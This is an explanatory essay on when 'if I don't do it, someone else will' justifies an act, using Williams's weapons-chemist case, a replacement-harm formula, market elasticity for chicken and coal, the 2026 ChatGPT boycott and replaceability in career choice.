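# When "someone else will do it anyway" is a good argument

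## The argument and what its truth depends on

People say "If I don't do it, someone else will" to defend an act even though they admit it would be better if nobody did it. Scientists use this defence for weapons research, governments for arms sales, and companies for building technology they acknowledge is dangerous. The defence depends on a comparison between what happens if the speaker acts and what happens if the speaker abstains and another person, firm or country steps in.

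In a much-discussed example from *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) asks whether George should take a job researching chemical and biological warfare. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work, partly because poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife works to support the family, they struggle to find care for their small children, and the strain is harming them all, especially the children. An older chemist who knows about their situation says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that does this research. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man is not keen on them either, but he points out that the job and the laboratory will still exist if George refuses. The job would then go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and is likely to "push along the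 research with greater zeal than George would". The older man admits in confidence that he is offering to help partly because this other candidate alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Williams thought a utilitarian, who judges an act by how much good or harm results from it overall, must tell George to take the job and consider the answer obvious. Williams doubted that it was obvious, because he held that people are specially responsible for what they themselves do.

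### Three claims

Written out in steps, the defence looks like this:

1. If I abstain, someone else will do it.
2. The outcome will then be no better than if I had done it.
3. An act is wrong only if abstaining would have led to a better outcome.
4. So it is not wrong for me to do it.

The argument is valid in the logician's sense, because its conclusion follows from its premises whether or not they are true. Here, "valid" has its everyday meaning, which also requires the premises to be true. Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that one can check, at least roughly. Premise 3 can't be settled with market data because it is a moral principle.

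People who use the argument often conflate three claims. The no-difference claim is that abstaining changes nothing, the permission claim is that I may therefore act, and the duty claim is that I ought to act because I would do it better than whoever comes next. George's older friend makes the no-difference claim when he says that the laboratory will carry on regardless, then comes close to the duty claim when he worries about the zealous rival. Strictly, these are inconsistent, because if the rival would speed up the research, George's refusal makes things worse. Likewise, anyone who takes a distasteful job to keep a worse person out of it cannot consistently say that it makes no difference who takes it.

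The argument needs premise 3 to get from "it makes no difference" to "I may do it", and the usual counterexamples target that premise. Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, remarked that somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer, a gas-chamber attendant or a police force's chief torturer, and that most of us would not take the excuse seriously from any of them. *If I don't do it somebody else will*, an essay on the website Butterflies and Wheels, describes a group of young men who come across an old person alone. One of them is set on robbery and can't be talked out of it. The essay dismisses the idea that one of the others would be blameless if he did the mugging instead as absurd. The torturer and the mugger may be right that someone else would do it, so the examples challenge the step from that fact to the conclusion that they may do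 it themselves.

Glover still accepts something close to premise 3. According to *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes on his paper, he holds that an act that truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he thinks such acts are much rarer than they look, because people overlook side effects. The political philosopher James Christensen also disputes the facts. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), he discusses what he calls the inconsequence argument, that selling weapons to an oppressive regime can be permissible because its victims end up no worse off than they would have been without the sale. His main reply is that they often do end up worse off.

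The claim that George has a duty to take the job needs still more support. Even if his taking it would have the best results, it does not follow that he must. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2014) ranks careers by how "ethically preferable" they are and sets aside what anyone is obliged to do, since the top-ranked career could demand too great a sacrifice to be anyone's duty.

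### Someone else will, and my share is too small

Glover distinguished "someone else will do it" from a similar excuse, "my own share is too small to matter." People use the second excuse for not giving to famine relief, because any one gift is tiny compared with the need, or for leaving a heater on during a power shortage, because doing so might keep the whole community without electricity for only an extra hundredth of a second.

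He answers the small-share excuse with what he calls the principle of divisibility. Where a harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, even if the fraction is too small for anyone to notice. In his supporting example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. A week later they plan to do it again but have qualms, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans. They reason that none of them has harmed anybody, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean. The villagers still get no lunch, but anyone who counts an unnoticeable share as zero has to accept the bandits' reasoning.

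None of this answers the claim about replacement. Suppose a hundred-and-first bandit is waiting outside the village to take the place of anyone who drops out. A bandit who stays at home on principle then saves the villagers nothing. Someone who switches off a heater, by contrast, has no reason to expect a neighbour to switch on another to make up for it, so abstaining really does remove a small harm. When there is a replacement, abstaining doesn't remove the harm, however large, because somebody else causes it instead. The excuses "my share is tiny" and "someone else will do it" therefore need different answers, and "every little counts" doesn't answer an arms dealer who says that someone else would make the sale.

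Glover also discusses voting, where a single contribution may make no difference at all. One more vote for a candidate changes the result if the election is tied, but not if the candidate is already winning comfortably. The tie is a threshold, a point where one more contribution triggers a large change, while contributions elsewhere trigger none.

### What would have happened otherwise

Both excuses rely on the same measure of what a person does. Benjamin Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, defines the consequences of a decision as the difference between what happens when someone makes it and what would have happened otherwise. This difference is usually called counterfactual impact. MacAskill gives the example of Sophie, who could work for a charity in the developing world and save ten lives a week. If she turns the job down, the charity hires somebody slightly less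 good who saves nine. Her counterfactual impact is one life a week, although she would save ten people a week herself. The same measure applies to harmful work. A weapons chemist whose replacement would get nine-tenths as far is responsible, on this measure, for the remaining tenth.

Replacement means another agent doing the act, or much the same act, *because* the first one abstained. This causal condition is easy to miss in the phrase "someone else will do it anyway". Suppose two dealers each sell a thousand rifles to the same militia. If the second would sell its thousand whatever the first does, it is not a replacement, and the first dealer's refusal leaves the militia with a thousand rifles instead of two thousand. The refusal makes less difference only if the second dealer sells more because the first has stopped. "Others are doing it too" is therefore a different claim from "others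 will do my part if I don't", and a much weaker reason for going ahead.

### The formula

Five quantities decide how the comparison comes out.

- H is the harm done if I act.
- H′ is the harm done if a replacement acts in my place. A replacement who is less able, or who starts later, does less of it, and a more zealous one does more.
- p is the chance that a replacement appears, from 0 to 1.
- R is the good that comes about through other people's reactions to my abstaining: colleagues who think again, or rivals who hold back as well.
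- C is the good I give up by abstaining, such as a salary and what it would have paid for, less whatever good I would do with my time instead.

If I act, the world gets C and suffers H, so the balance is C − H. If I abstain, it gets R and can expect to suffer pH′, so the balance is R − pH′. Subtracting the balance for acting from the balance for abstaining gives

**gain from abstaining = H − pH′ + R − C**

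Judged by outcomes, the argument succeeds when this gain is zero or less, that is, when

**pH′ ≥ H + R − C**

If the gain is exactly zero, acting and abstaining are equally good, which is enough for the permission claim. The duty claim requires a gain below zero, and even then only someone who thinks people must always do what has the best outcome will accept it. The no-difference claim, taken literally, has the strictest factual conditions, since it is true only if p is 1, H′ equals H and R is zero.

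Suppose an act has H = 100, R = 0 and C = 5. Any unit works, as long as it is used throughout.

| Chance of replacement (p) | Harm by replacement (H′) | H − pH′ + R − C | Gain from abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 − 90 + 0 − 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 − 50 + 0 − 5 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 120 | 100 − 108 + 0 − 5 | −13 |

In the top row, a replacement is 90% likely and would do exactly the same harm. This is about as strong a case of "someone else will" as most people could honestly make, but abstaining is still better. Because there is a 10% chance that nobody steps in, abstaining avoids 10 units of harm on average, while acting brings only 5 units of good. The argument would succeed here only if p reached 0.95.

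"I would probably be replaced" is thus a different premise from "I would certainly and fully be replaced", and the difference matters more as the stakes rise. If both harms are ten times larger, so that H and H′ are 1,000, while C stays at 5 and p at 0.9, the gain from abstaining is 95 and the break-even chance of replacement rises to 0.995. The excuse therefore requires a higher chance of replacement for large wrongs than for small ones, unless what the agent gets out of the act grows along with the harm.

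The argument can also fail because the replacement is only partial. If someone is certain to step in but would do only 80 units of harm instead of 100, because they are less skilled or start later, abstaining gains 100 − 80 − 5 = 15, where the 5 is what the agent gives up (C). The effect on others (R) can defeat the argument by itself. If replacement is certain and identical, the harms cancel and abstaining gains R − C, so when R is greater than C, the argument fails however likely replacement is.

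The bottom row illustrates the duty claim. The replacement would do a fifth more harm, which turns a gain of 5 into a loss of 13. The estimate of how much worse the replacement would be is the only difference between the top and bottom rows. It is worryingly easy to get wrong, and the person making it is usually the one who collects C.

The total harm can also be the same even when the victims are different. MacAskill imagines a philanthropist who makes money by speculating on wheat, which hurts poor people by making prices more volatile. If she hadn't taken the job, someone else would have speculated on different commodities and hurt different people. So even if H and H′ are equal, some of the people she hurts would have been fine if she had turned the job down.

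### George's numbers

Williams built his example so that every term either favours taking the job or drops out, because he was disputing the idea that this kind of sum is all there is to consider. The older chemist says that the job will "certainly" go to the rival, so p is 1. The rival's zeal makes H′ larger than H. George's family is in real need, so C is large. R drops out because Williams concludes that George is too obscure to set a precedent and that other people have probably already made up their minds about such work. Williams also granted that examples like his can arbitrarily cut off a person's other options, and that this objection might be made against George's case in particular.

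Glover discusses the same sort of job but allows the scientist other options. A scientist who turns down weapons work might find more useful research to do, which lowers C. Accepting the post also lends it some respectability among colleagues who value the scientist's opinion. One could object that whoever took the job would do the same, but Glover replies that this ignores the good a refusal on principle can do. Disappointed applicants only complain about the shortage of jobs in science, whereas someone who has turned the post down on moral grounds does a little to discredit the field and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. So Glover thinks R is small but real, while Williams put it at next to nothing. Which of them is right surely depends on who is refusing. Glover says that a refusal from someone like Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, but that most people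 attract no such interest. He also concedes that one can always construct a case in which the sums favour taking the job, by giving the scientist little standing, a large family and hardly any prospect of other work.

Outside philosophy, the weakest assumption in George's case may be that someone else would "certainly" take the job. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours based some of its early guidance on the idea that if one person didn't take a job, another applicant would do most of the same good, but it later retreated from this view. Todd (2015), in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*, wrote that when someone turns down a skilled job, the employer often has no suitable substitute and leaves the role empty.

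### Individuals, companies and states

For an individual such as George, the replacement is another applicant, buyer or worker. For a company, it is a competitor. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses at the US Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 frequently suggested that the development of AI was unavoidable. For a state, the replacement is another state. In 2019 American lawmakers voted to stop supplying weapons to the Saudis and Emiratis for a time, and the Trump administration objected that someone else would make the sales, according to Defense One's *'If We Don't Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will' Is a Myth* (2023).

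The letters mean the same thing at all three levels, but p is harder to estimate at the higher ones. An employer can at least tell George who else has applied. A government has to guess another government's plans, and much can depend on that guess. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on whether countries should compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence, points out that if rivals such as China are not planning to build it quickly, there is no urgent need to race them.

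## What one person's purchase or subscription changes

When George turns down the laboratory job, one identifiable chemist takes it instead. But when a shopper gives up chicken, the price falls very slightly and thousands of other customers each buy very slightly more than they otherwise would, without knowing they are replacing anyone. Some replacement of this kind happens in almost any market, so a buyer needs to know how much to expect.

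### How other buyers make up for a refusal

Suppose a group of people stop buying a product. Sellers now have more than they can sell at the old price, so they lower it. Some of the remaining customers then buy more, which offsets part of the group's reduction. Some producers make less because the product is less profitable, and total sales fall only by this drop in production. The price stops falling once the extra buying and the drop in production together equal the amount the group gave up.

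The split depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to the price. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought or sold when the price changes by one percent. S is the elasticity of supply. The elasticity of demand is negative, since people buy less of most things when the price goes up, so D is its size without the minus sign.

Now say that the refusal amounts to 1% of the market and that the price falls by x percent. The other customers buy Dx percent more and the producers make Sx percent less. These have to add up to the missing 1%:

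Sx + Dx = 1, so x = 1 ÷ (S + D)

Production falls by Sx percent, which is S ÷ (S + D) percent. Since the group refused exactly 1%, this is also the fraction of its refusal that survives:

**surviving share of a buyer's refusal = S ÷ (S + D)**

A seller who abstains sets off the same process in reverse. If sellers withhold 1% of the market, the price rises by x percent, rival sellers make Sx percent more, and customers buy Dx percent less. The sum is the same as before, but now it is the customers' cutting back that survives:

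**surviving share of a seller's refusal = D ÷ (S + D)**

Take a market of a million units a year, with a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 0.5.

| | Buyers refuse 10,000 units | Sellers withhold 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Price | falls 0.4% | rises 0.4% |
| Other buyers | buy 2,000 more | buy 2,000 fewer |
| Other sellers | make 8,000 fewer | make 8,000 more |
| Fall in total quantity | 8,000 | 2,000 |
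| Surviving share | 80% | 20% |

The two shares always add up to 100%, so the stronger an excuse "someone else will" is for the sellers in a market, the weaker it is for the buyers.

The shares determine pH′, the expected harm by replacements, in the formula for the gain from abstaining, H − pH′ + R − C. If the refused units would have done harm (H) of 100, pH′ is 20 for the buyers and 80 for the sellers. With C at 5 and R at zero, the gain is 75 if the buyers abstain and 15 if the sellers do. The excuse therefore fails for both, although the sellers' is much better.

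All this assumes that the refusal is small compared with the market, that no single firm sets the price, and that every unit does the same harm whoever makes it. The measured effect also depends on how long people wait before measuring it. In *Against Inefficacy Objections*, a paper on giving up meat, McMullen and Halteman (2018) point out that a farmer who has already paid for sheds and land will usually keep them full when the price drops. Supply is then very inelastic, and other customers eat most of what the abstainers left. In farming, the response that matters takes six months to a year, by which time some growers have lost a contract or switched to other work.

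### Chicken

Economists have studied meat more than most of the goods people boycott. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites an estimate by the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk that the surviving share for chicken is 0.76. By that estimate, if Americans bought a million fewer chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 fewer. Under the buyer's formula, a share of 0.76 means that supply is about three times as elastic as demand, so the mirror formula gives a share of 0.24 for a chicken farmer who quits on principle.

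The number's second decimal place is uncertain, since Isaacs and colleagues mention further feedbacks, such as lower chicken production making feed cheaper, which would slow the fall in production. But they need only the number's rough size, which seems secure. American hatcheries produced 8.32 billion broiler eggs in 1997 and 9.62 billion in 2017, as both the population and the amount of chicken each person ate grew. When restaurants closed in the Covid-19 pandemic, a single processor was smashing 750,000 unhatched eggs a week.

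The philosopher Ted Warfield has a more sceptical objection. Money that a shopper doesn't spend on chicken goes somewhere else, for example to a phone company whose employees eat chicken, so perhaps nobody can know the net effect of not buying it. McMullen and Halteman estimate that a $100 phone bill leads to about 1.6 cents of new spending on meat and eggs, because about $75 of it becomes wages, people spend only a small part of extra wages on food, and very little of that goes on animal products. Even with the least favourable figures they could find, the total is $3.45, so spending the $100 on chicken has 28 times the effect.

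### Coal and oil

Mining and oil companies regularly make the seller's version of the argument in court, where it is called market substitution. They say that if their mine stays shut, customers will burn another company's coal and the climate will be no better off. In the formula, this means the surviving share is zero, which is strictly true only if customers buy the same amount at any price (D = 0) or rival producers can expand without limit at no extra cost.

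Estimates of the Keystone XL pipeline's emissions show how much this can matter. The pipeline would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day, mostly from Canada's oil sands, towards refineries in the United States. In its 2014 review, the US State Department estimated that this oil would add between 1.3 and 27.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The estimate was that low because the department assumed the oil would displace an equal amount of other oil, so the only extra emissions would come from oil sands being dirtier to produce. The same year, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute included the effect on oil prices. They calculated that each extra barrel would lower prices enough for the world to burn about 0.6 barrels more, which raised the top of the range to 110 million tonnes a year.

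The bottom of their range was close to zero, because producers might have got the same oil out by rail or by another pipeline. People arguing about Keystone often treated as one question whether the same producers would find another route and whether different producers would fill the gap if they didn't. The answer to the second was that different producers would fill about 40% of the gap.

In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), the company behind a proposed coal mine in New South Wales argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal elsewhere. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, refused the mine because of its emissions and its effect on the landscape and the nearby town. He found that the company had not shown that other mines would take its place. He also held that an unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a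 hypothetical other mine might cause it too. That second reason would apply even if replacement were certain, so no estimate of elasticity could have answered it.

Judges elsewhere have mostly kept to the economics. In 2017 a US appeals court ruled that the Bureau of Land Management had been irrational to assume that other coal would fully replace the roughly two billion tons it was leasing out if those leases were refused, since a supply that large affects the price. In 2020 another appeals court threw out the approval of Liberty, an offshore oil project in Alaska. The government's model had implied that emissions would be higher without the project because the replacement oil would come from places with weaker rules. The model produced this result by leaving out the fall in foreign consumption as the price rose. In 2024 the High Court in London quashed permission for a coal mine at Whitehaven,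 whose developer had said its coal would replace American coal.

The argument has also had some success. In 2024, Australia's Full Federal Court let stand a minister's decision on two coal mine extensions, in which she had relied partly on substitution. But the court considered whether she had reasoned lawfully, which is an easier test to meet than whether she was right about the coal market.

### Crates of 25

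Elasticities describe what large groups do. When 10,000 people give something up, it makes sense to say that the price falls by a fraction of a percent. But no price changes when one shopper leaves one chicken on the shelf, and the butcher very probably doesn't notice. This doesn't show that each member's share of the 0.76 is zero.

The standard reply is that shops order in batches, so a single purchase occasionally has a large effect. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) imagines a butcher who gets chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate each time he has sold about that many. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more chickens, so each chicken bought adds an average of 25 × 1/25 = 1 chicken to the butcher's orders. The crate size doesn't affect this average. With crates of 100, the customer is a quarter as likely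 to trigger an order, but the order is four times as large.

Kagan points out that whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the total number of chickens sold that day, not on who happens to be the 25th customer. If the shop sells 67, the butcher orders two crates, and would have done so if any one of the 67 customers had stayed away, including whoever bought the 50th chicken. If it sells 150, every customer is pivotal, meaning that each one's choice changes the outcome, because with only 149 sales the butcher would have ordered five crates instead of six. A customer can't usually tell which sort of day it is, so the chance that their purchase changes the order is still 1 in 25.

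Customers can sometimes tell whether their purchase will change an order. If somebody reliable proves to you that exactly 66 other people will buy chicken today, you know that yours won't, and Kagan accepts that his argument then gives you no reason to abstain (apart from any influence on other people, which is R).

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, thinks that ordinary shoppers are much closer to that position than they realise. In his example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement. They cost him almost nothing, so he prints 20,000 at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and lets a neighbour burn the rest in a stove. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000, so a single sale could trigger 5,000 extra shirts. But a sale would add one shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the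 18,001st that month, and anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows that the chance is far lower. Budolfson holds that meat is similar, because every stage between the farm and the shop has slack that can absorb a small change before it reaches the next.

Kagan-style reasoning isn't mathematically guaranteed to hold. The effect of crossing a threshold may not be large enough to make up for the small chance that one purchase crosses it, and when a buyer knows that the threshold is far off, the expected effect of the purchase can be close to zero.

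McMullen and Halteman compare the shopper with a voter in a state where one candidate is far ahead. Polls and past results give the voter good evidence that the race isn't close, but a shopper has no comparable evidence about how close a supermarket is to its next order of chicken, let alone its wholesaler. Knowing that there are buffers doesn't help. If a warehouse restocks only when it is nearly empty, the buffer works like a very large crate, and the shopper still doesn't know how close it is to running out. If a shop throws away a steady few birds a week because tracking them would cost more than it saves, it will do so whatever one customer buys. McMullen and Halteman also doubt that the buffers are large, because margins in farming and food retail are thin and a firm that habitually overproduces will go out of business.

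There is also an argument from addition, which I find hard to get around, in Isaacs and colleagues

If a million extra purchases lead to 760,000 extra chickens, the effects of each successive purchase must sum to 760,000. The average is 0.76 chickens per purchase, so if yours has much less effect than that, somebody else's must have more. *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, a 2020 paper by the philosopher Brian Hedden, also supports the point that not every purchase can be less effective than average. An ordinary shopper has no reason to think that their own purchase is, though an employee who knows the store's ordering policy might.

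Even cases designed to defeat the calculation may not defeat it completely. The philosopher Andrew Chignell describes a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens every month so long as it sells between 19.9 and 20 million sandwiches, and its sales have stayed in that range every month for ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying a chicken's worth of sandwiches there still leads to more than 0.08 of a chicken. That is far below 0.76, but the expected harm still outweighs the benefit if the bird's suffering is more than twelve times as bad as the sandwiches are good.

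In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell asks those who appeal to buffers how many people would have to change their behaviour to break through them. If the number is too large to reach, a whole movement of abstainers would be wasting its time too, so what one person should do doesn't conflict with what the group should do. If the number is within reach, each person has some chance of helping to reach it.

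So "my purchase is too small to register" is a weak excuse for buying chicken, and only about a quarter of the effect of abstaining is lost to other buyers. These replies all try to show that one purchase might make a difference. Nefsky points out in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that one can also accept that it makes no difference and still hold that there is a reason to abstain.

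### Cancelling an AI subscription

These calculations are harder to apply to a chatbot subscription. The customer pays a flat fee and uses as much or as little computing as the plan allows, so cancelling reduces revenue and frees some computing capacity, but not necessarily in proportion.

The revenue is easier to estimate. Most households that pay for AI pay $20 a month, and the average subscription lasts seven months, for a total of $140, according to figures from the bank PNC reported by CBS News. Someone who cancels in protest deprives the provider only of what they would have gone on to pay. That may not be much, because turnover is high. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) describes a study of card payments by 174 million consumers, led by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School, in which the four main providers kept between 20% and 45% of their subscribers over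 a year. So more than half of those who quit on principle would probably have left within a year anyway.

When a customer cancels, the company loses the fee but no longer has to supply the computing that customer used. 梁 (2026), in *赛博义父终于扛不住了*, a Chinese article on OpenAI's shortage of capacity, explains that light users may leave the company with a surplus, while heavy users of its complex models use far more computing than they pay for. A protester who hardly opened the app therefore costs the company money by leaving, while one who ran coding agents all day may save it some. It is unclear whether the company gains or loses when someone on the free plan quits. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* raised this question, since quitting would spare OpenAI the cost of answering but could also make investors trust the company less. Which effect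 is larger probably depends on how closely investors watch user numbers.

When capacity is scarce, somebody else uses whatever the protester gives up. A company can't build a data centre in a month, so in the short run S is close to zero, and so is the surviving share of a buyer's refusal. This can happen without a fall in price. On 14 days of a 28-day period in October 2026, OpenAI restored the used-up allowances of customers of Codex, its coding tool. At the end of the month it began metering Codex and ChatGPT together by the amount of text processed. A company that can loosen or tighten limits like this can pass spare capacity to its remaining customers without changing the subscription fee.

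Demand, at least, has been estimated. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied businesses that pay for AI models by the amount they use. They compared days on which different suppliers of the same model changed their prices, and found that a 1% higher price cut use by slightly more than 1%. Setting D at 1 gives a surviving share of S ÷ (S + 1). With illustrative values of S, about 9% of a refusal survives if supply can barely expand (S = 0.1), and 80% survives if companies can expand easily over several years (S = 4). Some businesses in the study will have switched to another supplier of the same model, so D for AI as a whole is presumably below 1, which would make the surviving share larger. People with a monthly chatbot plan may also respond differently from businesses that pay by the token.

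There is some evidence that lost subscriptions could lead to fewer data centres over the longer run. Futurism reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned that the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts unless its revenue grew, and described paid ChatGPT subscriptions as its largest source of revenue. This is a threshold case, because computing contracts are so large that one subscriber has only a minute chance of affecting an order. But OpenAI was spending more than it earned, and the investors' money covering the gap is a buffer of the sort Budolfson describes. As long as investors are willing to pay for growth they expect in five years, a modest dip in this month's fees may not change any orders. According to Financial News (2026), boycott organisers argued instead that a company losing money is especially exposed. Both views could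 be right at different times, since the boycott could have little effect while investors are confident and a larger one when they are already nervous.

The effect of cancelling also depends on where the customer goes next. The Harvard study found that people increasingly treat ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes and are much more loyal to AI than to any one provider. This makes a boycott easy and effective for someone who objects to OpenAI in particular, because the company loses the whole fee and the customer gives up very little by switching. But switching achieves almost nothing for someone who objects to the pace of AI development, because the same $20 now pays for a competitor's chips.

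Giving up chatbots altogether costs more, though perhaps less than one would expect. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford working paper, reports that American adults surveyed in March 2026 wanted a median payment of $11.40, and a mean of $124.50, to go without such tools for a month. C is therefore small for a typical user but very large for a minority who rely on the tools.

### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

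The QuitGPT campaign offers something like a test. By mid-February 2026, Financial News reported, its organisers claimed more than 700,000 participants in a protest against political donations by OpenAI's leadership, and were recommending Gemini, Claude and open-source models as alternatives. The boycott surged after 28 February, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an agreement to run the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026).

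Most people put the size of the ChatGPT boycott at 2.5 million, which is under 0.3% of more than 900 million users. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* explained that the campaign's count drew on website pledges, social media shares and app usage data, so it is not a count of cancelled subscriptions. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20-a-month subscription, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, but the number of paying customers who left must be far lower because the count includes people who shared a post.

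Independent data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower show that many people reacted immediately. In the United States, removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February from the day before, compared with a typical rise of 9%, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% and then by another 5%, while downloads of Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, rose by 37% on 27 February and 51% the next day. Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, as Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026) reported. This is weak evidence of lost revenue, since deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription and most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

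Later figures need adjusting for ChatGPT's growth. Removals of the app were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Sensor Tower data in TechYes' *Openai chatgpt downloads slow down ipo*, a copy of an article from The Verge. But ChatGPT had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, and more users means more removals even if nobody is angry. Removals per user were therefore up by about 30% in April, a noticeable increase but not a mass departure.

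User growth slowed from 168% a year in January to 78% in April. No one knows how much of that the boycott caused. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* argued at the time that ChatGPT was already losing ground because its rivals had improved and were free to try.

Claude's gains have the same problem. Its paying customers rose by roughly 75% between January and mid-May, with a jump in sign-ups in March, according to card data covering about 28 million American consumers reported in *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (The Next Web, 2026). Yet the steepest rise came between late January and the end of February, mostly before OpenAI signed anything, and *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* (EMARKETER, 2026) credited new products and marketing along with Anthropic's own dispute with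 the Pentagon. *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (Frommer, 2026) found that OpenAI still had about five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March, although the average Anthropic customer spent $63 that month and the average OpenAI customer $22.

To measure what the boycott cost OpenAI, researchers would need to follow the same cardholders through February and March and compare their cancellations with the usual rate. The same data would show how many of those who cancelled then paid another AI company. The totals suggest that few gave up on AI. Claude kept growing through the spring, and ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in May, faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

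## What changes when a worker turns down a job

Someone who turns down a job is declining to sell their labour, whereas shoppers and subscribers who abstain are declining to buy. The argument that "someone else will do it anyway" was much stronger for sellers of chicken than for buyers, and employers can often choose from many applicants. If the argument works anywhere, it should work for careers, and in the early 2010s some people who advised idealistic graduates thought it did.

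### Sophie and Schindler

Sophie, the charity worker in MacAskill's example, would save ten lives a week, but the runner-up for her job would have saved nine, so she adds only one. Her other offer is a job paying $150,000 a year, of which she would give away two-thirds. Somebody else would take that job if she declined it, but they would keep nearly all of the money, so almost none of her donations would have happened without her. MacAskill guesses that she could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she would have done by joining would have happened anyway. He concludes that she does 40 times as much good by donating (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5). The better charity accounts for a factor of ten in this estimate, and replacement accounts for only a factor of two.

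MacAskill then applies the argument to what he calls morally controversial careers, such as jobs in oil, arms and parts of finance, though he rules out becoming a hit man or a concentration camp guard. Most people think it is wrong to kill one patient and use her organs to save five others, and taking a harmful job to donate the earnings can look similar. He describes two conditions under which he thinks the cases differ.

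One is that the job makes none of its supposed victims worse off. If Sophie becomes an engineer at an oil company, he argues, the company emits about as much carbon dioxide as it would with another engineer, and her donations help some of the people climate change hurts. If those people were well informed, they would all ask her to take the job.

The other condition covers jobs that change who gets hurt, such as the wheat speculator's. The harm has to be a side effect that the worker foresees but does not intend. MacAskill compares a worker who does less harm than her replacement would to someone who diverts a runaway train from five people towards one. He compares a worker who does as much harm or more to a pilot who bombs a munitions factory knowing that civilians will die. In that case the good has to be much greater than the harm, so saving 101 civilians would not justify killing 100.

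MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who made mess kits and later ammunition for the German army and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. He thinks Schindler would have been right to do this even if he could instead have escaped and saved far fewer people. Anyone who objects to working for a harmful employer in order to do good has to explain why Schindler deserves admiration.

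Schindler's case shows that working for an immoral organisation is not always wrong. But he is a poor model for an oil engineer, because he deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another owner would have, so H was lower than H′. An engineer who tried this would risk losing the salary she meant to give away. She is also likely to be better at the job than her replacement. MacAskill assumes that a charity picks the stronger applicant, and an oil company presumably does the same. If she is better at extracting oil, some people are worse off because she took the job, and the first condition is not met.

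MacAskill also accepts that someone who takes a job she hates so that she can donate may burn out, or adopt her colleagues' values and keep the money. In the second case, C shrinks while the harm continues.

### Where the replacement comes from

A replacement usually has to leave, or pass up, some other job. Todd points out that an applicant who loses a post to you can work elsewhere, perhaps at another organisation that does good, and may displace somebody there. Refusing a job sets off the same chain in reverse. If George turns down the weapons laboratory, his rival takes the post and leaves a vacancy at, say, a fertiliser company. Another chemist then leaves a third job to fill that vacancy. Usually nobody can trace the whole chain, but if George ends up in the fertiliser job, he and his rival have swapped places, and his refusal matters only as far as they differ in ability or zeal.

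Economists avoid tracing who replaces whom by asking how many people end up doing each kind of work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, worked through this for careers. In a comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Todd called Christiano's analysis the best attempt he knew of. The reasoning is the same as for chicken, with wages in place of prices. A newcomer lowers the wage slightly, so employers hire a few more people, and that increase is what the newcomer adds to the total. The lower wage also leads some existing workers to leave, which is the reverse of others filling a job that someone turned down.

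A worker sells labor, so the share of a refusal that other workers don't offset is D ÷ (S + D), where D measures how strongly employers respond to wages and S measures how strongly workers do. Todd's comment gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for this share, depending on the job market. The share is 0.2 when D is 1 and S is 4, and 0.8 when D is 4 and S is 1.

The range is too wide to settle many real decisions. Suppose a job does 100 units of harm, its salary would pay for 30 units of good, and R is zero. If the share is 0.2, turning down the job prevents 20 units of harm but gives up 30 units of good, a net loss of 10. If the share is 0.8, turning it down prevents 80 units of harm, for a net gain of 50.

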